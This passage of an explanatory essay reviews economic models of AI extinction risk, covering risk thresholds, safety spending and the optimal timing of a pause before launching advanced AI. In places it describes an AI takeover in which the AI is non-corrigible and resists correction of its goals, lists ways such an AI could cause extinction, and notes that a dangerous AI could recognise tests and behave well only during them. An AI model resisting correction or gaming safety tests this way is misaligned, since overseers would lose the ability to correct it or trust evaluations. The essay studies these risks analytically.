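Welfare is the sum of everyone's utility over all future years. Later years count for less because the planner discounts them at a rate ρ and because deaths shrink the population at a rate m, but births at a rate b partly offset this. The weight on each year's utility therefore falls at a rate of ρ − b + m. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, and adding it up over time gives, per person alive today:

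U = 7/(ρ − b + m) − 1/(ρ − b + m + g).

Jones sets ρ − b at 1 percent. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the death rate m₀ is 1 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, growth is 10 percent. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the calculation is:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
- Threshold: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9 percent.

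If AI also halves the death rate, so that m₁ is 0.5 percent, welfare with AI is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458. The threshold is then 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

Jones repeats the exercise for other curvatures and for a singularity, meaning here that AI makes consumption infinite on the day of the launch. The thresholds are:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
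|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises the threshold only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Total welfare would be 300 if consumption stayed at today's level forever, and 350 if consumption were infinite. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year already brings welfare to 325, so a planner who accepts a risk of extinction to reach a singularity could lose 325 to gain another 25.

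If γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1. Estimates from people's behaviour are often around 1.5, between the values in the table. At 1.5, Jones's formula gives a threshold of about 10 percent for 10 percent growth with no change in the death rate.

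The upper limit may not be fixed. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who points out that someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because there are better things to buy. If new products made possible by AI raised the limit from 7 to 10, the singularity threshold at γ = 2 would rise from 7 percent to 35 percent. Nobody knows how far new products would raise the limit, so the low thresholds in the table depend partly on the assumption that money will buy much the same things as it does now.

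### Why longer lives raise the threshold so much

Faster growth adds a little utility to years people would have lived anyway, while a lower death rate adds whole years, each worth 6 or more on Jones's scale. These added years don't lose value as they accumulate. Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units" because avoiding death from cancer and avoiding death in an AI catastrophe both give a person the rest of their life.

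In the formula, halving the death rate lowers ρ − b + m from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the main term a third larger. That alone would raise the threshold to about 26 percent. The extra economic growth from AI contributes only the last 3 points of the 29 percent.

Assuming that AI also halves the death rate raises the threshold at γ = 2 from 4.9 percent to 29 percent, so this assumption deserves the closest scrutiny. Jones has the death rate fall on the day AI is launched, and holds it at 1 percent forever if there is no launch. If AI took 20 years to halve the death rate, the threshold would be about 23 percent. If AI halved it at once, but ordinary medicine would have done the same within 50 years, the threshold would be about 20 percent. Both figures are still several times 4.9 percent.

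Jones also keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster. The planner counts the additional people as a benefit, and this benefit matters more when the planner gives more weight to the distant future.

### Dangers that arrive later

In Jones's second model, humanity is safe forever if it survives the launch. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider dangers that could come decades later. They study transformative AI, which would do every economically valuable task better than people can. They argue that growth would explode only if people handed the important decisions over to the AI, since slow human decision-making would otherwise hold growth back. They call this handover an AI takeover and expect it to be irreversible.

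After a takeover, extinction can come about in two ways. The AI may have the wrong goals from the start, or it may start with good goals and later resist attempts to correct them, which makes it non-corrigible. Let p₁ be the probability that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong at that point, and p₄ that it is non-corrigible if they are right. The total probability of catastrophe, often called p(doom), is:

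p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of 50 percent, the total is about 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the separate steps, so they use the formula mainly to show how different beliefs can lead to the same total. They describe five ways for things to go wrong:

- The AI places no value on people and uses the energy and materials they need for something else.
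- Its goals are too narrow and leave out something people need, such as fresh water or oxygen. People might survive for years, until a new technology let the AI stop providing it.
- Its goals are too broad and include something lethal, such as a new and irresistible drug.
- It pursues growth whose side effects build up, from pollution to the risk of war, and it doesn't change course because its goals are locked in.
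- It stops working after people have come to depend on machines that they can't maintain themselves.

The planner compares these futures with a world that never builds transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner vary growth under AI from 5 to 40 percent, the discount rate from 0.2 to 5 percent, and curvature from 0.7 to 2. Their preferred case has 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and a curvature of 1.5. The table uses that growth rate and discount rate, except in the third column, which gives the range over all their combinations.

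| Curvature (γ) | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Range over all combinations | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable long-run hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | any below 100% | 22% to any below 100% | 20 years | 8.9% a year |
| 1 | 45% | 5.5% to 91% | 42 years | 1.7% a year |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 0.05% to 0.30% | 196 years | 0.009% a year |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 0.0001% to 0.0013% | 379 years | 0.00004% a year |

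A planner who discounts the future at 3 percent a year would accept certain extinction 196 years from now in exchange for advanced AI. At that rate, everything that happens after 196 years has only about 0.28 percent of the total weight, which is the same as the highest immediate risk the planner would accept. The two columns therefore express the same threshold in different ways. A planner who cared more about the distant future would insist on a much later date.

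The last column applies to the fourth kind of failure, in which the hazard rises towards a ceiling as consumption grows. Growiec and Prettner also try a version with no ceiling, where the hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption. In that version, a planner with a curvature of 1.5 or 2 would refuse AI at any rate of increase large enough for the computer to register.

A risk of extinction is easier to accept if it comes later. In the preferred case, a planner facing a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction would tolerate a further 1.2 percent chance that a non-corrigible AI kills everyone after 50 years. With a curvature of 2, the planner would refuse whatever the later risk, because a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction is already too much.

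### Why the two papers disagree

At a curvature of 1.5, Jones's formula gives a threshold of about 10 percent, while Growiec and Prettner get 0.28 percent. They assume faster growth under AI than Jones does, which should raise their threshold, but it is lower, mainly because of the value they assign to staying alive.

Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum needed to survive and set utility to zero at that minimum. Their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that would be $17 million per year of life. At a curvature of 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, which explains thresholds of around one in 100,000.

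People don't behave as if their lives were worth that much. They take dangerous jobs for modest extra pay, and Jones's figure of 6 is much closer to standard estimates of how they trade money against risk. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption and everything else in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case stays the same, the threshold rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. With log utility, their assumptions make a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, and their thresholds are then similar to Jones's.

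Their calculations also leave out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might protect people from other causes of extinction, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and that this would favour using it, but they reply that these dangers are tiny compared with the one AI would add. That may be true of extinction, but ordinary deaths are far more common. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, the annual discount on future years in their preferred case would fall from 3 to 2.5 percent. The threshold would then rise from 0.28 to about 17 percent, even with the very high value they place on life.

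These differences matter more than a moderate disagreement about p. Of the two experts, one puts the risk at 2 percent and the other at 10 percent. With Jones's threshold of 4.9 percent, forgoing AI is optimal on the second expert's distribution but not on the first's. With longer lives, the threshold is 29 percent and launching is optimal on both. With Growiec and Prettner's threshold of 0.28 percent, forgoing AI is optimal on both. The verdict changes, even though the experts' estimates of p do not, because it depends on the value of life and health, which AI researchers have no special knowledge of.

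### Paying to lower the risk

Refusing to build AI is not the only way to avoid a catastrophe, since a society could also spend money on making AI safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate how much consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain of a good outcome. They do this only for log utility, because at higher curvatures the planner would either reject AI or pay almost everything. At 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the planner would pay:

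- 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction.
- 92 percent to avoid certain extinction in 100 years.
- 94 percent to avoid a 10 percent immediate risk followed by a 10 percent risk after 50 years.
- 25 percent if both of those risks were only 1 percent.

The percentages are less extreme than they look, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 percent a year. Giving up 87.5 percent of it leaves people about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. The first few years would still be terrible, with consumption starting at an eighth of today's level. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. They may well be right, but their figures are for guaranteed safety, which nobody can provide, and don't show how much actual research spending would reduce the risk.

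*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests a reason for low spending on prevention. People who expect that humanity may die out become more impatient, and impatient people invest less in preventing distant disasters.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will go ahead and includes the effectiveness of safety spending. If society spends a share s of its income, the best share satisfies:

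s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption, which is $10 million per life divided by yearly consumption of $56,000. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. Jones counts only the interests of people alive now. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of roughly 0.3 percent.

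Jones's full model starts from a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Starting from a risk of 0.5 percent, the best share would be 8.3 percent, and from 2 percent it would be 23.2 percent. If spending could remove at most a fifth of the 1 percent risk, the share would fall to 5.9 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn at random, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best share was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it.

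These shares look too high on Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $130,000 a person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as one. If it counted all ten, the best share would be about 15.8 percent at a starting risk of 10 percent, and zero at a starting risk of 1 percent unless spending were more effective than Jones assumes. This doesn't undermine the simpler argument that removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million. It is an open question whether anyone can remove that risk for less, and Jones ended a July 2025 talk on the paper by asking what evidence there is that such spending works.

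Spending on safety can also change whether a planner should forgo AI. If γ is 2 and AI doesn't raise life expectancy, the threshold is 4.9 percent, so a planner facing a 6 percent risk should forgo it. But if safety work cut the risk by a third, to 4 percent, launching would be better than never launching, as long as the work didn't cost too much.

### Objections the economists concede

Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones grants that this could justify lower risk thresholds. Growiec and Prettner raise the same problem and suggest an evolutionary reason for the intuition: a population can recover from individual deaths but not from losing everyone at once. This objection weakens the mortality effect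 most, because if extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, curing diseases can no longer offset it one for one.

Growiec and Prettner also warn that a single number, the curvature γ, describes both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. No value of γ would fit someone who is very cautious about extinction but relaxed about income that varies from year to year. Growiec and Prettner add that a few company heads and political leaders will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take existential risks. Thresholds calculated for log utility may predict how much risk such leaders would accept, but that doesn't give everyone else a reason to accept the same risk.

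Both papers count only consumption and survival. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that this leaves unspecified much of what would make life good after advanced AI. People might be rich and long-lived but have no say in how the world is run, and Jones's formula would count that as a complete success. Growiec and Prettner list permanent loss of control among the possible catastrophes, but they don't give it a value of its own between extinction and abundance. They also don't calculate the middle course in their scenarios, where transformative AI arrives, people stay in charge and growth rises only moderately. If that were achievable, the alternative to a risky takeover would be better than 1.75 percent growth, and the planner should accept even less risk.

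The main models' most serious omission is that p never falls. Jones acknowledges in the conclusion of the 2023 paper that safety research may reduce the risk, and that it may be best to delay AI until further reductions are no longer possible. Only then would the thresholds apply. In the example with γ at 2, launching at a risk of 8 percent is worth 0.92 × 341.7, or about 314, so never launching is better at 325. But launching at a risk of 3 percent would be worth about 331, before subtracting the cost of the wait. A planner who could quickly get the risk down to 3 percent should therefore wait and then launch. Waiting can also be best when the risk is already below the threshold. At a risk of 4 percent, launching now is worth 328, which beats a permanent ban but may not beat a short delay. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lets safety research lower the hazard of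 every later model, but nobody has yet measured how productive that research is.

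## How long is it worth waiting for AI to become safer?

If safety research lowers p while the world waits, a government can also launch advanced AI later, rather than only now or never. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out how long it should wait. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a dangerous operation. The patient could wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die of the disease in the meantime.

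Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now and measures them mostly in years of life. In his models, the best delay is usually between zero and about 15 years, and it depends on both how high the risk is and how fast it falls.

### Launching now or never

The first model leaves out waiting. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now gives people more expected years than never launching if:

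(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97 percent. Jones's threshold was 29 percent when AI halved the death rate. Bostrom's is much higher because AI cuts the death rate by a factor of 35 and because this first model does not discount later years.

If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent. It would rise to 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, and to 93 percent if it were ten times as good. All these figures are for the chance that everyone dies, which could be lower than the chance of building an AI with the wrong goals, because such an AI might not kill everyone.

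### The condition for waiting

The second model lets the world choose a launch date. Until the launch, people die at a rate m0 of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch they die at a rate m1 of 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a proportional rate s, so a launch after t years has a risk of pe^(−st). Expected remaining life is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t))/m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − pe^(−st))/m1.

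The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second term is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Delaying the launch slightly has three effects, which are easiest to state as rates per year of delay. People gain one year of ordinary life. The risk of catastrophe falls by sp, which is worth sp/m1 years. But a fraction m0 of people die before the launch, and each of them loses the (1 − p)/m1 years they could have expected after it. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while:

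1 + sp/m1 > m0(1 − p)/m1.

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in p gives the condition for waiting:

p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s).

If the risk of catastrophe at launch (p) is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year (s = 0.10), a year of delay initially gains about 71 years of expected life and loses 17.5. If p is 5 percent, it gains 8 and loses about 33, so launching at once is better. If the risk doesn't fall at all (s = 0), delay is worthwhile only when p > 1 − m1/m0, where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after launch. This is the 97 percent threshold from the first model.

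The right side of the condition doesn't depend on the starting risk. The best plan is always to wait until the risk has fallen to the threshold and then launch. Recalculating partway through the wait gives the same launch date, so a planner has no reason to abandon the plan. The best delay is:

t* = (1/s) × ln[p(m0 + s)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if the risk is already at or below the threshold.

| Rate of safety progress (s) | Threshold | Best delay at p = 5% | At p = 20% | At p = 50% | At p = 80% |
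|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | none | none | none | 20 years |
| 0.10 | 19% | none | 3.5 months | 9.5 years | 14 years |
| 0.30 | 7% | none | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 0.70 | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |

If the risk starts at 50 percent (p) and falls by about 10 percent a year (s = 0.10), launching now gives people 700 expected years of life. Waiting 9.5 years lowers the risk to 19 percent and raises the expected years to about 900, even though a fifth of the people alive today die during the wait.

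These results agree with the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apart from two discrepancies. First, Bostrom states safety progress as the percentage of the risk that disappears each year, so 10 percent a year corresponds to an s of 0.105. At a 20 percent risk, using 0.105 instead of 0.1 raises the best delay from 3.5 months to 8.1 months. The delay is so sensitive because 20 percent is barely above the threshold, where launching and waiting are almost equally good. The eight-month wait adds only about ten months to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Second, the paper appears to contain an error, because for a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, its table gives a delay of 14.3 years but its formula gives 31.4.

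Very slow and very fast progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting removes too little risk to make up for that year's deaths. When progress is fast, waiting is very worthwhile, but only for a short time, because the risk soon reaches the threshold. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay is zero for any s below about 0.024. It rises to a maximum of 9.6 years when s is about 0.08, then falls to 3 years when s is 1.

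Assuming a lifespan longer than 1,400 years would barely change the threshold. Even if a successful launch made people immortal, the threshold at an s of 0.10 would rise only from 19 to 20 percent, because people who die while waiting and people who die in a catastrophe lose the same future. But if AI extended the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent.

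### How many people die during the wait

A constant death rate of 1/40 a year before the launch gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. Among about 8.2 billion people, it implies around 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76 percent of the population. Most people alive today are far from old age, so their risk of dying is low now and will rise later.

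The launch-or-never threshold stays at 97 percent, since it depends only on total life expectancy. But the condition for waiting compares the safety gained in the next year with the deaths in that year, so it should use the current death rate. With m0 at 0.76 percent, the threshold for waiting falls from 19 percent to between 6 and 7 percent at an s of 0.10, and from 54 to 25 percent at an s of 0.02. The best delay for a 20 percent risk and an s of 0.10 would then be years instead of months. The threshold would rise during a long wait as the people alive today grew older. But for short delays, Bostrom's constant death rate makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it would be. This bias affects all the delays in the paper's later models.

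### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adds features that change how people value the years before and after the launch. The table shows the best delay when safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year. Each row adds one feature to the row above. At a starting risk of 5 percent, launching at once is best in every row.

| Version of the model | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
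|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% yearly discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Adding risk aversion over life years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth about 33 years, compared with 18 for a normal remaining life of 40 years. The prize is much smaller, so people should take more care to avoid dying early. The discount rate ρ enters the condition next to s:

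p > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + s).

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year (s = 0.10), the highest risk worth accepting drops from 19 to 16 percent. The effect is much larger when safety progress is slow. With no progress, the highest risk worth accepting drops from 97 to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years. If it falls by only 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 142 years. At the model's death rate, fewer than 3 percent of the people alive today would still be alive by then, so for them waiting that long is almost the same as never launching.

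The better life would be after the launch, the stronger the case for launching sooner. With a 3 percent discount rate and an s of 0.10, the threshold rises from 16 to 26 percent if life becomes twice as good, and to 34 percent if it becomes ten times as good. In this case it can never exceed 35 percent, however good life becomes, because a better future makes it more important to live to see the launch but also more important that the launch succeeds. Without discounting, doubling the quality of life hardly changes the threshold, because the 1,400 years already outweigh everything else.

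Bostrom points out that discounting can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards is much better, since impatient people want the better life sooner. In the paper's tables, the effect of discounting also depends on how fast safety improves. If life becomes twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years. If the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, the same change lengthens the best delay from 22 to 31 years.

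The last row of the table allows for people who value extra years less the more they already have. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or kill them, even though their average remaining lifespan would be unchanged. Bostrom represents this caution with a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. This number isn't comparable to Jones's γ, because it applies to years of life and γ applies to consumption.

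A curvature of 0.26 is still mild caution. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin flip but accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse that too. When the risk starts at 50 percent or more and falls by 10 percent a year, this person would wait until it fell to about 21 percent before launching, compared with 25 percent for someone with no risk aversion. Raising the curvature to 0.35, Bostrom's highest value, lengthens the delay for a 20 percent risk from 1.1 to 1.9 years. Research on medical choices among ordinary lifespans may be a poor guide to how people would feel about taking a one-in-five chance of dying for a chance to live for centuries.

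### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the models have assumed that someone could launch the AI today and that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Bostrom deliberately leaves loose. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. Researchers in Phase 1 can study only weaker systems, while in Phase 2 they can examine the real one and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of safety progress at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns:

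- For the first 0.3 years, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, which removes 30 percent of it.
- Over the next year, it falls by 25 percent.
- For five more years, it falls by 5 percent a year (10 percent in half of the scenarios).
- After that, it falls by 2 percent a year.

The first 1.3 years remove almost half of the risk, and at the slower rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pauses therefore tend to end when safety progress slows. If AGI were available now and the third stage ran at 5 percent a year, the best pause would be 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. These figures include the discounting, better lives and risk aversion from the table. Launching could still be dangerous after the best pause, since an initial risk of 50 percent would still be about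 26 percent after 1.3 years.

Bostrom also asks what would happen if the world could shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, with the risk falling by 5 percent a year until then. For a starting risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years before deploying it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come 8.7 years earlier than if the world waited the ten years and then deployed AGI at once. For a starting risk of 80 percent, it would come 2.8 years earlier. It would come later, by about nine months, only for a starting risk of 99 percent.

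This is an argument against stopping the training of stronger systems today, but for a pause once AGI exists. It fits Amodei's complaint that a pause in 2023 would have come too early for anyone to learn much from it. But it depends heavily on the burst of progress, and Bostrom chose the rates for illustration. The model also assumes that the burst would be just as large if the world skipped ten years of earlier safety research. If researchers needed those years to learn how to study an AGI safely, rushing through Phase 1 would lose part of the benefit of Phase 2. The plan would also fail if competition or poor security kept developers from stopping once they had AGI.

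The best length for a pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. Suppose AGI is available now. If death rates fell to the 1-in-1,400 level without anyone deploying AGI, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5 percent. If they doubled instead, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would fall from 1.3 years to under seven months.

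Bostrom thinks deaths are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly around the time AGI arrives. New weapons or a war could kill many people quickly, while new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. But even the prospect of better medicine would favour waiting. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI, because most of them could expect to live that long.

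### Testing before launch

A fixed delay is a poor plan if researchers can learn during the delay how dangerous the AI is. In Bostrom's testing model, the true risk when AGI arrives is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, with each value equally likely at first. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The AI's chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

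At the fastest rate of progress, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers that average to 24 percent, and a failure raises it to 64 percent. The best policy therefore depends on the test results. If AGI were available now and later progress were slow, an AI that started with a 1 percent risk would still launch only after 1.4 years on average, because nobody would know at first that it was safe. One that started at 99 percent would launch after 8.9 years.

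Testing lengthens the average wait in some of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shortens it in others. In the scenario just described, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to just over 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If progress in the third stage is twice as fast, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility increases by 3 to 4 percent in these two scenarios and by less than 2 percent in the other six.

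The gains are small partly because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. The model may also overstate the value of testing, because it assumes that a dangerous AI is more likely to fail than a safe one. A dangerous AI that recognised the tests and behaved well during them could pass every time. Bostrom adds that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans when the results are bad. If dangerous AIs do tend to fail and decision-makers are willing to act on the results, the model supports ending a pause when evidence of safety arrives rather than on a set date.

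### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the basic model with an s of 0.10, someone with ten years left to live should prefer to launch at any risk below about 50 percent, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to launch only if the risk is below about 14 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so on life expectancy alone, they should want to wait as long as safety keeps improving and their death rate stays low. People who are poor or miserable have reason to want an earlier launch, much as poorer people accept more risk in Jones's model.

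Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor count as worse off, this view favours an earlier launch. Bostrom doesn't calculate by how much, but the basic condition allows a rough estimate. Suppose half the population has ten years left to live and the other half has 60. With equal weights, the threshold at an s of 0.10 is 36 percent. Giving double weight to the people with ten years left raises it to about 42 percent. Doubling or halving the rate of safety progress changes the threshold more.

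Giving priority to the worse off could also favour waiting, if the young counted as the worse off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. The old would then have little to gain from a launch, and the young could lose the normal lifespan that the old have already had. Bostrom accepts that this view would make the best delay significantly longer, but he rejects the view. He argues that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. People who are very old and ill also seem to put a high value on staying alive. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

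Concern for relatives probably makes little difference overall, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one to help their grandparents.

### Pausing in Jones's model

Bostrom's models measure the benefits of AI in longer and better lives, while Jones's first model is about economic growth. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden added a pause to Jones's model. In this version, growth is 30 percent a year while AI is running and 2 percent while it is off, and running it carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

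Houlden first tried a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause raised welfare only if the curvature of utility was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9 percent. The largest gain was 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and losses were around 0.4 percent. In every case, society should run the AI for longer after the pause because it is safer, so some of the benefit is extra growth instead of extra safety.

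Houlden then looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting cut the yearly risk by 10 or 20 percent. The best pause was 5 years in one case, which lowers the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and 13 years in another, which lowers it to 0.27 percent. But for many combinations of curvature and discount rate, it was best not to pause at all. Houlden concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either the curvature or the discount rate was low.

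That conclusion rested partly on a mistake. In August 2025 Houlden added a note saying that the code behind these results had found plans that were better than similar plans but not the best overall (local optima instead of global ones). With the corrected code, some pause was best in more cases. Houlden left the original table in place, so its zeros are not reliable evidence against pausing.

### How fast the risk has to fall

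The condition for waiting also gives how fast safety must improve to justify any delay at a given risk. In Bostrom's basic model, the rate of improvement, s, must be greater than (m0 − m1)/p − m0. The table converts this minimum to the share of the risk that a year of waiting must remove, first with Bostrom's death rate and then with the current one.

| Risk if launched now | Yearly cut needed, death rate 2.5% | Yearly cut needed, death rate 0.76% |
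|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 1% | 91% | 49% |

Deciding whether to pause therefore requires estimating both p and how fast waiting would lower it. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20 percent, but one thinks a year of safety work would remove 5 percent of it and the other thinks 20 percent. With Bostrom's death rate, the first should launch at once and the second should wait about three years. With the current death rate, both should wait.

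The rate also depends on how people use the time. Houlden assumes that waiting lowers the risk, but warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. If a pause stopped companies from training stronger models but added nothing to that research, s could be close to zero. In Bostrom's basic model, even a 50 percent risk would then not justify the delay.

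## What changes if future generations count?

The 19 percent threshold in Bostrom's basic model comes from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people alive now. An impersonal view counts everyone who might ever live. Extinction is then a much greater loss, while a delay does relatively little harm, because later generations would still get the benefits of AI. If safety work removes about a tenth of the risk each year and other dangers to humanity are small, the highest risk at which launching beats waiting falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent.

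### Why safety outweighs speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. Stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilization could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If a life lasts about a century, or 3 billion seconds, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than 10¹³ potential lives. Bostrom estimates that the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second if computers could run human minds, because a star could power about 10⁴² operations a second and a brain needs about 10¹⁷.

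These numbers seem to make speed matter more than almost anything else. Bostrom concludes that safety matters more, because a delay loses a sliver of the future and extinction loses all of it. Suppose civilization could last L years, each equally valuable. A delay of d years loses at most a fraction d/L of the total, and lowering the risk of extinction by Δ gains a fraction Δ. The delay is therefore worthwhile whenever:

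Δ > d/L.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If L is one billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, in line with Bostrom's figure. A six-month pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one part in two billion. Bostrom's paper used its title, "Astronomical Waste", for the loss from delay, but people now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

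The argument depends on the assumptions that future lives would be worth living, and that a life doesn't count for less because it comes later or because many other people exist. Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. But the argument fails under an ordinary discount rate. At 3 percent a year, a billion years of civilization count for only about as much as 33 undiscounted years.

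### Other dangers limit the wait

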